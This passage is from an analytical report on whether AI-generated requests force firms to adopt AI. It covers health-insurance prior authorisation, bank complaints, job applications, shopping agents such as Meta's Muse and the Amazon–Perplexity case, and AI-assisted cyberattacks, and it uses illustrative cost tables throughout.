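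Walmart put similar pressure on its suppliers in June 2003, when it announced that the hundred largest would have to put radio tags, which a scanner can read from a distance, on cases and pallets from January 2005. According to Baseline's *Wal-Mart’s Faltering RFID Initiative*, only about 600 of its roughly 60,000 suppliers were taking part four years after the announcement. Walmart had equipped five distribution centres, against a goal of up to twelve. The 600 probably included many of the largest suppliers, and so accounted for much more than 1 per cent of Walmart's stock. But an analyst quoted in GlobeSt's *Wal-Mart's RFID Day Passes* (2005) said that suppliers expected no return and had spent only "the bare minimum needed to comply". Supply Chain Digest judges that the programme was effectively dead by 2006. Balocco, Miragliotta and colleagues (2011), in *RFId adoption in the FMCG supply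 chain*, found that very little of the programme had become normal industry practice after seven years.

EDI and RFID differed in who gained from them. IMD's *RFID* reports that Walmart put its own gains from the tags at $8 billion but refused to share them or help with costs, estimated at $13 million to $23 million per supplier. Suppliers often attached the tags just before shipping, so they learned nothing useful about their own stock. RFID Journal's *Walmart Tries RFID Again* adds that Walmart was mostly alone in requiring tags between 2005 and 2007, so suppliers had to keep separate tagged stock for it. EDI was useful with many trading partners, and the furniture retailer was already trying to extend it to its other suppliers and customers. Walmart's threat was probably also less credible, since it could hardly stop selling the best-known brands.

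EDI and radio tags worked only if the supplier installed something, so the buyer had to insist. Most automated demand can reach a firm without the firm changing anything, because a chatbot can write an ordinary letter and an agent can use an ordinary website. The pressure to adopt AI then has to come from the number or length of the requests, or from the business the firm would lose by refusing them.

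### Health insurers and hospitals

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. Hospitals now use AI to write justifications and appeals, and insurers use it to sort and assess them. In a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, cited in KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), 84 per cent used AI or machine learning for some task. Stateline's *AI vs. AI* describes patients using AI to appeal against refusals too.

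The evidence of a surge is thin. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a workshop of insurers, hospitals, technology companies and officials, several of whom had seen "bot wars", automated exchanges that multiply the messages about each prior authorisation request. The report does not name them or count the messages. According to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Prior Authorization Volume Drops by 11% as Payer Reform Efforts Take Hold*, leading insurers reported 11 per cent fewer requests, a drop of about 6.5 million, after promising in 2025 to reform the process. The promised reforms included requiring approval for fewer services, which an insurer can do without AI.

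The number of requests could fall while the number of messages about each one rises. The Peterson Health Technology Institute puts the cost of one round of submission and review at $40 to $50 for the insurer and $20 to $30 for the hospital or doctor. The table uses the midpoint of each range and the illustrative assumptions that AI halves the cost of a round and that a request normally takes 1.2 rounds. It excludes the price of the AI.

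| Situation | Rounds per request | Insurer's cost | Hospital's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use staff | 1.2 | $54.00 | $30.00 | $84.00 |
| Both use AI, and the number of rounds stays the same | 1.2 | $27.00 | $15.00 | $42.00 |
| Both use AI, and rounds multiply | 3 | $67.50 | $37.50 | $105.00 |
| Only the insurer uses AI, and rounds multiply | 3 | $67.50 | $75.00 | $142.50 |

If rounds multiply, both sides pay more than they did before either had AI, but a hospital that went back to using staff would pay twice as much again. This is the mechanism in the argument from automated demand, and it would work on private firms. It is uncertain whether this is happening. The institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost of a claim, including the cost of the AI, but it did not show that the cost had risen either.

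Volume could grow most in appeals. Patients and doctors appeal against only 12 per cent of refusals by Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of Medicare, but 82 per cent of those appeals succeed. Out of 1,000 refusals, that is 120 appeals and about 98 reversals. If AI made appealing so easy that people contested all 1,000, and only half of the 880 additional appeals succeeded, there would be another 440 reversals. An insurer could buy AI to read the appeals, but it would save more by refusing fewer valid requests.

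It is also unclear who is reacting to whom. In the Becker's article *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*, the finance chief of Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group, says that hospitals are "chasing" the insurers. Insurers initially refuse more than 15 per cent of the clinic's claims, but under 2 per cent remain refused after appeals. Insurers blame hospitals for using AI to bill more aggressively. Insurers were also using algorithms to process claims long before chatbots, so much of their automation cannot be a response to AI-written requests.

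In survey figures given by the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 68 per cent of companies selling individual health insurance were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorisations, but only 12 per cent to refuse them. This gap fits the rules in several states, which require a clinician to make any refusal on medical grounds or forbid insurers to leave it to AI alone. A regulator is also requiring electronic links, as the car makers did with EDI. By 1 January 2027, Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of publicly regulated plan must run an interface through which a doctor's software can check what needs approval and receive the decision.

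The stronger pressure may come through prices. Hospitals use AI to write fuller notes, which lets them bill for more complex care. TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* reports one estimate that more aggressive billing with AI had added $2.3 billion to health spending. It also reports that insurers are responding with across-the-board payment cuts. Suppose AI raises a hospital's billing by 6 per cent and insurers then cut all payments by 4 per cent. A hospital with AI still gains almost 2 per cent, while one without it loses 4 per cent despite billing for nothing extra. Such a cut raises the cost of not adopting even if the number of claims stays the same. There is no sign yet that the cuts have driven adoption. In one survey, every large health system had already adopted AI for clinical notes, and the effect of the cuts is still unknown.

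### Complaints, job applications and telephone calls

British banks must answer complaints, much as courts must hear cases. A bank generally has eight weeks to reply, after which the customer can go free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman charges the bank a fee for most cases, whoever wins. By its own figures, it received about 306,000 complaints in the year to March 2025, up from about 199,000 the year before. Much of the increase concerned commission on car loans. Many of the cases came from claims companies, which submit complaints in bulk for a share of any compensation and can do so without chatbots.

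In response, the ombudsman has since April 2025 charged claims companies and other paid representatives up to £250 a case, after the first ten each year. A customer who uses a chatbot instead of a claims company pays nothing, so AI could bring back some of the complaints that the fee discourages. If it does, banks may want AI to investigate complaints, but they could also settle groups of similar ones on the same terms, as they have often done after mis-selling scandals.

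Insurers face a different problem, because the claim itself may be false. Allianz UK reported a 300 per cent rise in claims involving doctored photographs, videos or documents between 2021–22 and 2022–23. It did not clearly give the starting number, and most of that period came before good AI image generators. An insurer can ask for the original file or send someone to look at a damaged car, which takes time but does not require AI.

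Employers have no duty to consider every applicant. *The New York Times* reported in June 2025 that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45 per cent in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. The causes include AI tools that write and send applications, a weaker job market and one-click application buttons. Employers also seem to be using more AI. SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, found that 43 per cent of organisations used it for personnel work in 2025, up from 26 per cent in 2024. However, AI use was growing in most kinds of office work in those years, and many employers had screened applications with software well before chatbots appeared.

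Using AI to screen applications written by AI may also be a poor response. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for jobs. Employers used to favour bids tailored to the job, and the workers who wrote them were more likely to finish it. Once AI could write tailored bids, employers could learn little from them about the worker. Galdin and Silbert estimate that without this signal employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Software can read such applications faster, but it does not make them more informative. An employer would do better with a short test, a referral or an earlier interview, and it can close a vacancy after the first 200 applications.

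So far there are mainly predictions about automated telephone calls to firms. Contact Center Pipeline's *Are You Ready for Bots to Call?*, an opinion piece by an industry adviser, predicts that customers' software could contact ten companies at once and follow up every hour, and that call centres will need AI to keep up. It gives no call volumes and no example of a firm that adopted AI for this reason. However, the start-up Infinitus already sells software that phones health insurers to check patients' coverage.

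Call centres ration calls by making people wait. Waiting deters a person with a job and children but not a program, so a queue could turn away people while software stays on the line. The cheapest remedy is often to make the information available without a call. If hospitals' software keeps calling an insurer to ask whether a patient has cover, the insurer can provide the answer through a secure interface, and neither side needs software that can talk.

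### Shopping agents

Leading American retailers disagree about whether to admit AI agents that shop for customers, even though these agents could bring in more orders. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop on other companies' websites, on 8 September 2026, and Amazon began blocking it twelve days later. On 21 October Walmart announced that it would admit outside agents, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Each agent gets its own profile in the customer's account, with a spending limit set by the customer. Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse, according to Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026).

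Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, lists Amazon's objections to Muse: Meta gave no warning, Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and it appears to store customers' login details. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. These objections have little to do with volume. Meta says that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment details. Amazon does not oppose purchases by agents in general, and James (2026), in *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*, notes that it has itself taken an opt-out approach to them.

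The main legal dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August.

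Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so in the court's view the customer had entered Amazon's system, using the assistant as a tool. An agent that acts more independently, or whose maker's servers contact the shop directly, could still break the same laws.

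MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling was only about a temporary order, so the case is undecided. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead. Its customers have agreed to conditions of use that, according to Amazon, forbid unauthorised agents. If Amazon wins, a shop will need little more than a clause in its terms to keep agents out.

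Meta's Muse agent has spread quickly. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Setting up an account does not mean making a purchase, however, and International Business Times says that neither Amazon's approach nor Walmart's has yet shown that shoppers are ready to let an agent pay.

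Figures for agents' traffic come almost entirely from companies that sell tools for managing it, and they disagree widely.

| Vendor | What it reported | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Cheq | Agent traffic rose a hundredfold in 45 days after Muse and a rival, Instinct, came out | Agents are still a small share of traffic |
| HUMAN Security | Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851 per cent in a year | The starting level was very low, and programs collecting training data still made up 67.5 per cent of AI traffic |
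| DataDome | 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February 2026, up 5 per cent on the previous quarter | The count includes programs that only collect or index pages |
| Cloudflare | Bots made 57.5 per cent of requests for web pages in June 2026 | Most bots are not shopping agents |

The Cheq figure comes from *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026), the HUMAN Security and Cloudflare figures from *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and the DataDome figures from *Spoofed AI agents flood websites, straining defences* (Mitchell, 2026). A rise of 7,851 per cent means about 80 times as much traffic, so if agents had made one visit in 100,000 the year before, they would now make fewer than one in 1,000.

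Agents may still cost a shop more per sale than people do. Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted in Information Age, says an agent might look at 5,000 websites for a purchase where a person would look at five. Most of those sites would serve pages without making a sale. But the extra visits burden their servers rather than their staff, and a shop can manage them by limiting how often each visitor may load a page.

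Some firms are building for agents instead. Osmonbekov cites an analyst at the data company PitchBook who names eight, including Visa, Stripe and DoorDash, that have launched interfaces through which agents can use their services by typed command. Stripe, a payments company, reports that agents issue 70 per cent of the data-fetching commands sent through its interface. Many of these firms sell to software developers, who took up agents early, so their experience may not apply to a furniture shop. These interfaces are also ordinary software, so a shop can take thousands of orders from other people's AI without using any itself, much as the food wholesaler could receive electronic orders and print them out.

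A typical shop's choice between blocking agents and admitting them depends on how many sales it would lose by blocking. Suppose a shop takes a million orders a year at a profit of $3 each, and an interface for agents costs $100,000 a year to run. If agents bring 3 per cent of its orders, and a third of those customers would go elsewhere when blocked, blocking costs the shop $30,000 a year in profit. At 15 per cent, blocking costs $150,000, which is more than the cost of the interface. The share of customers who would leave depends on whether rival shops admit agents, so each shop that does so makes blocking costlier for the rest. Amazon can block agents for longer than most shops because fewer of its customers are likely to leave.

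Blocking agents also requires a shop to recognise them, which is getting harder. Mitchell reports that many sites cannot identify agents reliably and that some malicious programs pretend to be well-known agents. A shop that tightens its checks will sometimes obstruct real customers. However, payment problems are holding agents back, because nobody has settled how an agent should pay or who is liable when it buys the wrong thing. The PitchBook analyst thinks agents cannot take a full part in the online economy until these questions are settled.

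### Attackers

Of the automated demands on private firms, AI-assisted attacks come closest to one that a firm has to meet, because it cannot refuse to be attacked or charge hackers a fee. The number of these attacks appears to have risen sharply. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the earlier rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though breach reports seldom contain proof of how the attacker worked.

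The British agency's advice does not support the idea that firms need AI to respond. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Much of that practice is old advice, such as installing updates promptly.

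AI changes the speed of attacks more than any other part of them. Suppose a firm installs updates once a month, fixes come out at random times in between, and attackers need some days after each fix appears to learn how to exploit the flaw it repairs. The table shows the share of fixes the firm would not yet have installed when attacks began.

| How often the firm updates | Attackers need 20 days | Attackers need 2 days |
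|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 33% | 93% |
| Every 7 days | 0% | 71% |
| Every day | 0% | 0% |

If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from 20 days to two, monthly updates go from moderately risky to almost useless, while daily updates still work. A firm that updates monthly then has to change how it works, but not necessarily by adopting AI. Some firms update monthly because updates can break old systems and staff need time to test each update. AI could help with the testing, but replacing the old systems could also help.

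On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

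Defenders therefore used AI mainly to find the flaws. Website owners had to install an update or temporarily block access, and those who had never used AI got the same protection as those who had. Because one group of researchers with good tools can protect millions of sites this way, each firm is less likely to need to adopt AI itself. Anthropic took the same approach in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations its restricted Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could secure their software. This approach helps least where a firm has written its own programs, because nobody else will look for flaws in them. A bank with thirty years of private code has a better reason to use AI for security than a shop that runs a standard website.

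### The five conditions applied to firms

The table sets these cases against the conditions under which automated demand would force an organisation to adopt AI.

| Case | Duty to answer | No way to ration | Volume beyond staffing | Software can check requests | Permission to automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Yes, often to a deadline | No, insurers can require fewer approvals | Not shown, and requests fell by 11 per cent | Simple requests, but not disputed ones | For approvals, but often not for refusals |
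| Complaints to British banks | Yes | Largely, for customers acting for themselves | Not shown for AI | Partly | Partly |
| Job applications | No | No | For popular vacancies | Poorly | Yes, with legal limits |
| Calls from software | Seldom | No | No figures | Yes, for routine enquiries | Usually |
| Shopping agents | No | No, if the shop can recognise them | Orders need little extra staff time | Yes | Yes |
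| Cyberattacks | In effect, yes | Only by closing off access | Likely at large firms | Often | Yes |

No case clearly meets all five. Cyberattacks come closest, but good ordinary practice still stops most attacks. The duty to answer is firmest for complaints to banks, but their recent surge came largely from claims companies. In the other cases, firms have cheaper options than adopting AI, and most firms have used one.

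The conditions were written for public offices, however, and don't account for the competition that firms face. No law obliges a shop to serve AI agents, but if its rivals serve them and enough customers care, refusing may cost more than building an interface. Similarly, a hospital may lose money by not billing with AI if insurers have cut every provider's payments because some providers do. Competition can therefore put some of the same pressure on a firm that a legal duty puts on a court. But it rarely sets a deadline, and firms with loyal customers or a strong market position can hold out for longer.

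Researchers could measure this kind of pressure using payment cuts, which vary between insurers. They could compare hospitals that depend heavily on an insurer that made early cuts with similar hospitals that do not. If the first group adopted AI billing tools sooner, other people's AI would have forced adoption through prices, even with no increase in the number of claims. The comparison would have to look at small hospitals and doctors' practices, which have the least money for AI, because the large health systems have already adopted it for clinical notes.
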